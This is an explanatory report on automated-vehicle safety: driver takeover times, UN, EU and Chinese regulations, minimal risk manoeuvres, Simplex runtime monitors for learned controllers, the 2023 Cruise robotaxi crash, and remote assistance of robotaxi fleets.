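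Another approach is to have drivers share the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car. In an online survey of 1,260 owners, drivers of systems that share the steering were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in stressful scenarios, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Owners who prefer to stay involved may have chosen those cars, and survey answers may not match behaviour on the road. The San Antonio driver was using BlueCruise, which shares the steering, but wasn't touching the wheel.

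### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, including what the industry calls "Level 2++". S&P Global reports that it requires the car to monitor the driver constantly. According to Vezess, if the system starts a manoeuvre without asking and the manoeuvre causes a crash or breaks a traffic law, the driver is still responsible. The regulation thus lets cars do more of the driving but still relies on drivers to catch the cars' mistakes, which the evidence suggests they become less likely to do.

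A separate EU rule requires cars to have a system that tracks drivers' gaze and warns them when they are distracted. It has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026, and it covers both manual driving and partial automation. Popa (2026) reports in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* that, in the week the EU rule was extended to all new cars, the head of NHTSA questioned whether driverless cars should still need manual controls.

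The United States has no equivalent performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require systems in new Level 2 cars to detect repeated short glances away and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it. It also asked for mandatory records of when Level 2 systems are on and what warnings they give. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that either car was using BlueCruise. Europe has no common database of crashes involving these systems, Vezess notes, so it may be hard to tell whether the new cameras prevent crashes.

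## Taking back control at short notice

At Level 3, the driver does not have to monitor the road continuously, but may be halfway through an email when the car signals the driver to take over. This arrangement works only if the signal comes early enough for the driver to start driving well.

### A takeover step by step

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while the person in the driver's seat types on a phone. Roadworks ahead have covered the lane markings.

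1. **Detection:** The car's software recognises that it can't follow the lane much further.
2. **Warning:** The car issues a takeover request, such as a tone and a flashing message.
3. **Looking up:** The driver notices the request and looks at the road.
4. **Understanding:** The driver sees the cones, the narrower lane and a lorry alongside.
5. **Decision:** The driver chooses to slow down and follow the cones.
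6. **Action:** The driver puts down the phone, takes the wheel and brakes or steers.
7. **Steadying:** The driver corrects those first movements until the car is running smoothly in its lane.

These steps can overlap or change order. A startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding the scene.

Takeover time usually means the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers generally identify this first action by a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal. The measure leaves out detection before the request and steadying after the driver's first action.

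Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the car after taking over. Researchers measure it by how hard the driver brakes, how steadily the car keeps its lane and how close it comes to a collision, but Liang and colleagues found no generally accepted standard. A driver who jerks the wheel one second after the request has a short takeover time but possibly very poor takeover quality.

### How long drivers take

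Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers in which nothing was wrong. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and resumed control when the car asked them to. The simulated car travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) in normal motorway traffic, and requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

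Most experiments give drivers much less time. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

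| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Driver looking at a task, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 s |

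*Five or fewer studies.

Phones seem to delay takeovers largely because they occupy the hands. Earlier work by Zhang and others found that moving the arms from a task to the controls takes longer than noticing and processing the request. In a statistical model that also compares different experiments, handheld devices have a smaller effect, lengthening a typical urgent takeover from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. Age made no clear difference.

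There is much less evidence on sleepiness. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness because too few studies had recorded it, and asking people to close their eyes in an experiment is different from having them fall asleep on a dull motorway.

The first row of the table shows that drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time, perhaps because they check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. This affects how to read the other rows. The driver who took 25.7 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment could have taken over faster, and the 2.72-second average would be longer if nobody hurried the drivers.

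A designer also can't rely on the average takeover time, because about half of drivers may need longer. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. The averages also leave out people who never responded, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

The driver's time budget is the time between the request to take over and the point where the system reaches its limit. Experiments often use 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for distracted drivers. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed a comparison, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. However, drivers may mistake a very early request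 for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Quick responses that go wrong

Short time budgets make people respond quickly, but often badly. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under time pressure or heavy mental workload reacted fast and then braked or steered too hard. Eriksson and Stanton worry that designers will use seven-second budgets from emergency experiments for routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway. A sudden swerve may be justified to avoid a crash, but at an ordinary exit it needlessly endangers other traffic.

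*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who found that drivers could hardly ever regain stable control in some situations. These researchers recommended that the car stop by itself in those cases, without requesting a takeover.

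Air France Flight 447 shows that people can take back control quickly but badly. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, one of the two pilots in the cockpit announced within about two seconds that he had the controls.

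He then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot recognised the stall. The captain, who returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, did not recognise it either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

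The crew had much longer than a driver would have, and at first they only needed to keep the aircraft's angle and engine power steady. But they had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and the aircraft gave them misleading cues. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, then came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so a sudden handover doesn't always end badly. The accident shows that even several minutes may not be enough for someone who has misunderstood what is happening.

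A better takeover request might help people understand the situation. Zhang and colleagues found that warnings indicating where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, but suggested that they could still improve takeover quality. A designer who measured only takeover time would probably discard these warnings.

### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars. People in a simulator know that they can't get hurt, so they may respond less urgently than they would on the road. They also know that researchers invited them for a reason. Someone who gets a request to take over every 30 to 45 seconds is unlikely to be as surprised as an owner who hasn't had one for a month.

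Practice may make the results look better than they should, because a private owner's first real emergency is closer to a driver's first trial than to later ones. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first.

Takeover times in real cars can be quite different from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues describe records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with each manufacturer's average between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Some of these are shorter than most simulator results, but the manufacturers' test drivers may well have been watching the road. Testing the most worrying case, a drowsy person with a phone at 130 km/h, in a real car would endanger that person and everyone nearby. Zhang and colleagues think simulators can still show which conditions slow drivers down, even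 if the number of seconds is wrong.

### How far ahead a car can know that it will fail

At 130 km/h a car travels about 36 metres per second. The table converts some of the times above into distances, assuming the car keeps its speed.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Slightly more than the average takeover time | 50 m | 108 m |
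| 7 s | A common budget in experiments | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | The usual minimum before an automatic stop under UN rules | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s | Eriksson and Stanton's slowest takeover | 428 m | 928 m |

How much notice the car can give depends on why the driver has to take over. Its map can show the end of a motorway many kilometres ahead, so even the slowest driver in the table could have enough time.

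The car's sensors limit how early it can detect a blocked lane. If they recognise a stationary lorry at 250 metres, a plausible range for good equipment in clear weather, the car has about seven seconds at 130 km/h. A ten-second request would have had to come 111 metres earlier. But the car can stop without the driver. The braking distance is

d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. Firm braking at 5 m/s² from 36 m/s takes about 130 metres. The car can therefore avoid the lorry by braking promptly, while a car that waited ten seconds for the driver would hit it.

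Other failures give almost no notice. A computer may break down suddenly, or the software may misread the road without detecting its mistake. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. If the software never detects the error, it issues no request for the driver to respond to.

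### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original rules allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system that runs above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

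The regulation sets the timing of the request by the kind of event:

- **Planned event, such as a motorway exit:** The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.
- **Unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather:** The request must come as soon as the car detects the event.
- **Failure:** The request must come as soon as the car detects the failure. If the failure is severe, the car may begin an automatic stop immediately.

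A takeover request starts with a visual signal and either a sound or something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. At the same time, the car switches off any film or email on its own screens. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins to stop by itself, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It has to keep driving in the meantime.

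For a planned event, the driver gets more than ten seconds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds before it begins to stop. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres and nine seconds. The request would therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit unless the car slowed down earlier. Since the driver can also take over while the car is braking, they have about 19 seconds in total. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took longer than that, though a car braking loudly to a halt might have prompted them to respond sooner.

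In an emergency, however, the regulation requires the car to act by itself. It must be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and it must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. Provided that the car detects the danger, this removes one of the strongest objections to Level 3, that someone may not put down a phone in time.

The car must also check whether the driver could take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The driver counts as available only if they have shown at least two signs of it in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and deliberately moving their head. If not, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

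These checks can be slow to detect a driver who falls asleep. If the driver dozes off just after showing both signs, a car that used all the time allowed would take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 and wait at least another ten before it began to stop. In those 55 seconds it would travel about two kilometres at 130 km/h. This does no harm if the car can handle the road by itself, but if the system failed during that time, nobody would be able to drive.

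The checks also can't establish that a driver understands the situation. After a request to take over, holding the wheel ends the automation only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road ahead. A driver who brakes while holding the wheel can take over without that check. A driver could therefore take control before understanding the problem, repeating the mistake made on Flight 447.

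The United Nations regulation also requires the car to turn off only its own screens, leaving phone use to national traffic law. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever takeovers could be urgent and suggest moving them to a mounted display. That seems sensible, because the car can switch off a mounted display but can't make the driver put down a phone.

### China's new standard

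China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026 and plans to apply it from 1 July 2027. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that the standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. The systems must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver can take over.

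The value of that rule depends on what counts as being able to take over. A camera can fairly easily check that someone is awake and facing forward, but it is much harder to tell whether that person could steer round a crash within seven seconds of finishing a message. Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits and the user's changing role, according to 华尔街见闻's *工信部：对于L3级自动驾驶系统应具备驾驶人接管能力监测功能*. This could reduce confusion about who is supposed to be driving, but it doesn't give the driver practice in taking over.

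### Whether Level 3 is workable

Mercedes-Benz and BMW say they have pulled back from Level 3 for mostly commercial reasons, so their retreat doesn't necessarily mean that the handover failed in practice. BMW's research and development chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was too little demand to make Level 3 profitable, S&P Global reports. The German systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000, and until recently they worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways.

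Mercedes halted its programme in the United States because limits on speed, conditions and location had reduced demand, according to a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE in February 2026. The company still plans an improved Level 3 system in a few years. In a McKinsey survey cited by Reuters, the estimated cost of developing a motorway Level 3 system was up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of a Level 2 system for city streets. Stellantis shelved its own project because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand.

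These withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that the handover is unsafe. But the commercial and safety reasons overlap. Some of the limits that put buyers off exist because a car has to see far enough ahead and keep driving while it waits for a person to take over. Relaxing those limits could make the system more attractive, but it would also make handovers harder.

Other companies are going ahead. TimesLIVE reports that Ford plans to offer an eyes-off system on affordable electric cars from 2028, and that General Motors and Honda have also announced Level 3 plans. China conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025. Shanghai's trials allow the systems only on certain main roads, on clear days, at up to 80 km/h and away from roadworks, according to City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*. At 80 km/h a car covers 222 metres in ten seconds,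 compared with 361 at 130 km/h, and avoiding roadworks removes a common reason for an unplanned request to take over. These plans and permits show that companies and officials are confident, but they are no better evidence about safety than the withdrawals are.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, is among those who object to Level 3 on safety grounds. He told Reuters that a Level 3 car must detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver takes over, which takes "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". He thinks it makes more sense for regulators to allow Level 4 in enough conditions for people to find it useful.

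His objection is stronger for some handovers than for others. A planned exit looks manageable, since the car can request a handover early and stop if the driver doesn't respond. Roadworks or fog are manageable if the car can drive safely for another ten seconds and then stop. A severe failure is harder because the car may no longer be able to keep driving safely or stop, and the driver, whose response then matters most, has the least time. Under UN Regulation 157, a car in this state may fail to meet its other requirements but should still aim for a safe handover.

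The regulation partly deals with this through its definition of a severe system failure, which has to be very unlikely. If a manufacturer can show that, a Level 3 car seems defensible, and it would also be close to Level 4 because it would hardly ever need a person to keep it safe. If severe failures are more common than the regulation assumes, the manufacturer is relying on drivers to respond in a way that the experiments give little reason to expect.

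The handover is easiest to justify in a slow traffic jam. At 60 km/h, the car can stop in about 35 metres with the gentler braking of an automatic stop, and the vehicles around it are probably moving slowly too. However, few buyers have been willing to pay several thousand euros for a system that works only in such traffic.

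## Reaching a safe state without a person

A Level 4 vehicle cannot rely on a person to take over, so it has to detect when it can no longer drive safely, select a safe state and reach it with whatever parts still work. Engineers call the move to that state a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A computer crash is easy to detect because the computer stops sending its regular signal, and a second computer can react within a fraction of a second. Wrong sensor readings are harder to detect. If two speed sensors disagree, at least one is faulty, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Comparing them with a third sensor can reveal the faulty one, unless the same cause affects several sensors at once, as ice did on Flight 447.

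Mistakes that happen without a fault are even harder to handle. If the software misclassifies a person lying in the road as a plastic sheet, no self-test fails, because no part has broken.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, requires the system to diagnose its own faults and check whether it can still do the whole driving task. The system must start a minimal risk manoeuvre if it can't, or if it reaches the edge of its operational design domain. iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1:2024*, the international standard for these manoeuvres, covers them from start to finish but not the detection methods that trigger them, so a car could meet the standard and still start the manoeuvre too late.

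### Keeping enough parts working

Stopping requires brakes, electrical power and a computer to control the brakes, so a Level 4 car needs a backup for each. Pulling over also requires steering and a view of the next lane.

Identical backups protect against a broken part but not a bad design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety monitors, notes that conventional duplication remains vulnerable to faults that the copies share, which are common in machine-learning components. Two copies of a neural network that receive the same image will make the same mistake. A better backup uses a different method or sensor, such as a simple lidar check for anything solid in the lane.

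### What a car or a drone can do

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops in its lane | Brakes, and steering if the road bends | Traffic from behind |
| Car pulls over | Brakes, steering, and a view of the side and rear | Crossing another lane, or people at the roadside |
| Car drives on slowly to a better place | Almost everything | A second failure, or faster traffic |
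| Drone hovers | Motors and position sensing | A flat battery |
| Drone lands where it is | Motors and height sensing | Whatever is below |
| Drone returns to its starting point | Motors, navigation and enough battery | Obstacles on the way |

Reaching a safer stopping place tends to require more working equipment. A car that has lost its steering, for example, can't reach the hard shoulder. The ISO standard distinguishes a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the shoulder, but its published part sets test procedures only for the first two. Genorma's *ISO/AWI 23793-2* lists the part on shoulder stops as a new project in August 2024.

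EU rules require the car to stop in the "safest possible place" given the traffic and the road, which leaves much of the choice to the manufacturer. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. Once it has stopped, someone on board or working remotely may request that it move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, fast enough to clear a 100-metre bridge in a minute.

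A drone that loses its radio link may still be working perfectly, but its operator can no longer see the video or send commands. It makes sense for the drone to hover briefly in case the link returns, then fly home, landing on the way if the battery won't last.

Suppose the power-line drone is 3 km from its operator, flies at 10 m/s and has 12 minutes of battery left. In still air the flight home takes five minutes, so it could hover for up to seven. Against a 5 m/s headwind the flight takes ten minutes, so the drone has to leave within two, even with no battery kept in reserve. It also has to climb above the pylons if its direct route crosses the line.

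The best response to a lost link also depends on where the aircraft is. Landing at once may be safe over a field but dangerous over a motorway. The operator can choose a response before take-off, and that choice is the only control they will have if the link fails.

### The Simplex design

Choosing a safe state is easier if the machine starts early enough to reach it. The Simplex design tries to ensure such an early start when the main software is too complex to prove safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first proposed Simplex as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts: a capable but unproven controller, a simple controller proven safe, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine.

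1. The capable controller, often a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the machine is still in a state from which the simple controller could recover. Some monitors also check what the proposed command would do.
3. If recovery would remain possible, the command goes through.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the capable controller, and the simple one brakes or steadies the machine.
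5. The monitor hands control back once the machine is well inside the safe region.

The simple controller doesn't need to do the same job as the learned one. A neural network may drive a robotaxi across a city while its backup can only brake in a straight line. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller's commands reach the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. Letting a monitor overrule a person at the controls, rather than software, raises further questions.

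For simple machines, engineers can prove where the safe region lies. They look for a function V of the machine's state x that behaves like stored energy, so that it is zero at the balance point and positive everywhere else. Then they find a limit c such that the simple controller always reduces V within the region

R = {x : V(x) ≤ c}

except at the balance point itself, where V is already zero. A machine that starts inside R can't leave it under the simple controller and settles at the balance point. The monitor only has to calculate V and switch before it reaches c. This method gives a region no larger than the true one, as Nesti and colleagues point out, so its errors are on the safe side.

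An alternative is to calculate every state the machine could reach in the next few moments and switch if any is dangerous. This can take too much computing power for a machine that has to react in real time. Where the equations are too hard to write down, engineers may instead set limits on speed and distance from obstacles.

### One switching rule

Suppose the simple controller can only brake. The car's stopping distance is

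d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before it begins to brake and a the deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking. The monitor must therefore act while at least 50 metres are clear.

A monitor that checks ten times a second has to act earlier, at 52 metres, because the car moves two metres between checks. With the gentler braking of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 60 metres. On snow, where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it is 110 metres, so a monitor that assumes a dry road would switch much too late.

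Handing control back needs a larger gap than taking it away. If the monitor used 50 metres for both, a gap that fluctuated around that distance would make the two controllers alternate, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a machine unstable. The monitor could instead wait until 70 metres are clear.

### Where the design breaks

The monitor often relies on the same sensors as the controller it checks. If its distance reading is 10% too high, it will switch when the obstacle is about 45 metres away rather than 50, and the car will still be doing 24 km/h when it hits. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the monitor won't switch.

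The safe region is also hard to calculate in traffic because it depends on what other people do. When a car follows another at the same 20 m/s, a gap of 10 metres is enough if the monitor is designed on the assumption that the car ahead never brakes harder than 5 m/s². If the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be 25 metres. If it might hit something and stop instantly, the gap must be the full 50 metres.

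If the designer sets the minimum gap at 50 metres, the car will brake whenever somebody cuts in closer than that, which will happen all the time in a city. With a minimum of 10 metres, it will drive normally but may hit the car ahead in a pile-up. A monitor that stops the car too readily isn't necessarily safer, because unnecessary stops can also cause crashes, and a stopped robotaxi may have to wait in its lane for remote help.

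### Recent work on learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two machines with neural networks in the control loop: a rotating arm that keeps a rod upright, and a small rover with a camera and lidar. They used a mathematically derived safe region for the rod, and limits on speed and distance for the rover. They report that the backup handled the networks' unsafe behaviour on both machines.

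They also ran the networks and the safety functions in separate parts of one chip, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the networks' software couldn't reach the monitor or the simple controller. An earlier project had applied a similar split to drones. A failure of the chip itself would presumably still disable both parts.

The monitor can let a learned controller use only the states that engineers have certified as recoverable, and that region is often smaller than it needs to be. To make the monitor less restrictive, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several proven controllers instead of one. While it runs, the robot works out the safe regions for its current circumstances and can switch between the proven controllers to recover. The system stayed safe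 when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

*Synergistic Simplex* addresses unnecessary switching at an earlier stage, when the software interprets sensor data, by letting the learned and safety parts exchange information about the vehicle's surroundings. A previous design, Neural Simplex, allowed a limited exchange only in low-level control.

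Most driving monitors check only the next few seconds, for example whether the car might collide, leave the road or become unable to stop safely. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the check to the whole trip, including whether a command would leave the machine enough resources to finish. For the power-line drone, this could mean rejecting a closer pass that is safe in itself but would use battery charge needed for the flight home.

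These results show that the design can contain a bad learned controller when engineers can define the danger in advance. They are much weaker evidence about cars in traffic, because a rover in a laboratory can usually stop wherever it is, and its designers know what it might hit.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car, a Nissan, had just knocked into its path. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

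| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crossing against the signal. The robotaxi predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 s | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her in the next lane. |
| −2.0 s | The robotaxi stops tracking her, apart from brief detections. |
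| −0.78 s | She enters its lane about 6.5 metres ahead. |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | It stops. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. |

The technical investigation found that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, although Cruise described the initial impact as unavoidable. By the stopping-distance formula, the robotaxi would have needed to brake at about 7.5 m/s² after a quarter-second delay, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road.

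The pull-over is more revealing because Cruise had designed it as a safety measure. Moving out of traffic could have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but the robotaxi did it in a different situation. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a system that checked only for such failures would not have detected a problem.

The robotaxi had some of the evidence it needed. The woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The robotaxi had also recently tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost her. Koopman argues that this history should have been enough to make it wait for a remote assistant's approval before moving. Assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the robotaxi was pulling over.

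A much simpler check stopped the car early. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin, and the system responded to the wheel slip by slowing to a halt. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The check worked without recognising a person, which is a good argument for monitors that don't depend on the main software's interpretation of the scene.

According to Carrier Management (2024), technical investigators found that the robotaxi could have made an emergency stop in place. Cruise had a reason to avoid such stops, since San Francisco officials had complained about its cars blocking streets and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. He recommends that a car wait briefly after any detected collision and not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. A short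 wait delays other drivers, but that seems justified when the car has just hit something it can't identify.

Koopman's account relies on partly redacted reports, which he recommends treating as the version most favourable to Cruise. The company's first reports to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company recalled 950 vehicles the following month.

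### What the rules require after a collision

The EU's 2022 rules don't clearly prevent a repeat of the Cruise robotaxi's behaviour. After a crash, the system must aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is close to what the robotaxi did. It can't resume normal driving until its own checks, a person or both have confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe operational state. But this confirmation isn't required before the manoeuvre, and it doesn't have to come from a person.

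*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets a stricter rule for cars that park themselves, which must go directly to a minimal risk condition when they detect damage. In one approval test, an object representing the smallest road user the system can detect is placed beside the parked car, and the car must not start moving. A similar test after a collision, with a dummy partly under the car, would more closely resemble what went wrong in San Francisco.

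Regulators may also not hear about bad manoeuvres. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft UN rules required a report when a driverless car failed to reach its minimal risk condition, but not when it did so in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way (GlobalAutoRegs, *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC*, 2026). The draft didn't define an unsafe stopping place. Under that provision, a car that dragged somebody to the kerb and stopped there could count as having reached its safe state, although the collision might have to be reported separately.

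## One person supervising many vehicles from a distance

A driverless car that has stopped safely may need a person to get it moving again. That person can sit in a control room hundreds of kilometres away and help many cars in turn, so a robotaxi company doesn't need one employee per car. This works as long as the cars don't all need help at once.

### Monitoring, assistance and remote driving

Remote staff may monitor vehicles, assist them or drive them, and these jobs make very different demands:

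| | Remote monitoring | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Keeps an eye on a fleet and reacts to problems | Answers a vehicle's question or suggests a path | Steers, brakes and accelerates |
| Who drives | Vehicle | Vehicle | Person |
| Tolerable delay | Often several seconds | Seconds, if the vehicle can wait safely | A fraction of a second |
| Video | A map and status reports may be enough | Clear, recent images of the problem | A continuous wide view |
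| Attention | Thinly spread, for hours | On one vehicle, briefly | On one vehicle, without a break |

Delay matters most in remote driving, because the person steers by pictures of where the car was a moment ago. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report of a US investigation by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers about four metres at 50 km/h but 1.3 metres at 16 km/h, so driving slowly makes up for some of the delay.

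Markey had asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff cannot drive a lorry remotely. Tesla said that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort when it is stuck. They can take control only when the car is at or below 2 mph (3 km/h), and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo said that it doesn't use remote drivers, but it has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

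Monitoring needs less from the network but more from the person, since attention fades during a long watch. Zoox's staff monitor its robotaxis and guide a vehicle when it requests help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its assistants don't continuously monitor any vehicle and respond only to requests. This spares them the long watch, but nobody is watching for mistakes the car fails to detect.

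### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a robotaxi finds a removal van blocking a narrow street. Based on the descriptions that Waymo and Motional, another robotaxi company, gave Markey, the request might go like this:

1. The car can't tell whether to wait or go round. It stops and sends a question, with images and perhaps a proposed plan.
2. Software passes the question to a free assistant who has qualified to answer that kind of request.
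3. The car keeps working on the problem while the assistant looks. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anybody answers.
4. If the car is still stuck, the assistant approves its plan or suggests another path.
5. The car checks the path against what its sensors now detect. If a cyclist is about to enter it, the car waits.
6. The car passes the van, and the assistant becomes available to other cars.

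Waymo says its remote assistants answer within seconds on average. Little of that time is network delay. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so even a round trip to the Philippines takes about half a second. The rest of the time is spent finding a free assistant, who then has to look at the scene and reply.

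The car remains in control and can reject the assistant's suggestion, but this safeguard depends on how well the car interprets the scene. It can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. But if it requests help because it can't interpret the scene, it may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

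### How many cars one person can help

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it as

vehicles per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can run without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with it. If a robotaxi runs for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, one person can supervise 30/1 + 1, or 31 vehicles. After helping one car, the person has 30 minutes before it needs help again, which is just enough time to help the other 30.

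The formula assumes that requests arrive one at a time and at even intervals. Even then, an assistant with 31 cars never gets a break. Interaction time also has to include the time the assistant needs to understand an unfamiliar street. Goodrich and colleagues similarly note that attention spent helping a robot is lost to the person's other tasks; for a remote assistant, those tasks are mostly helping other cars.

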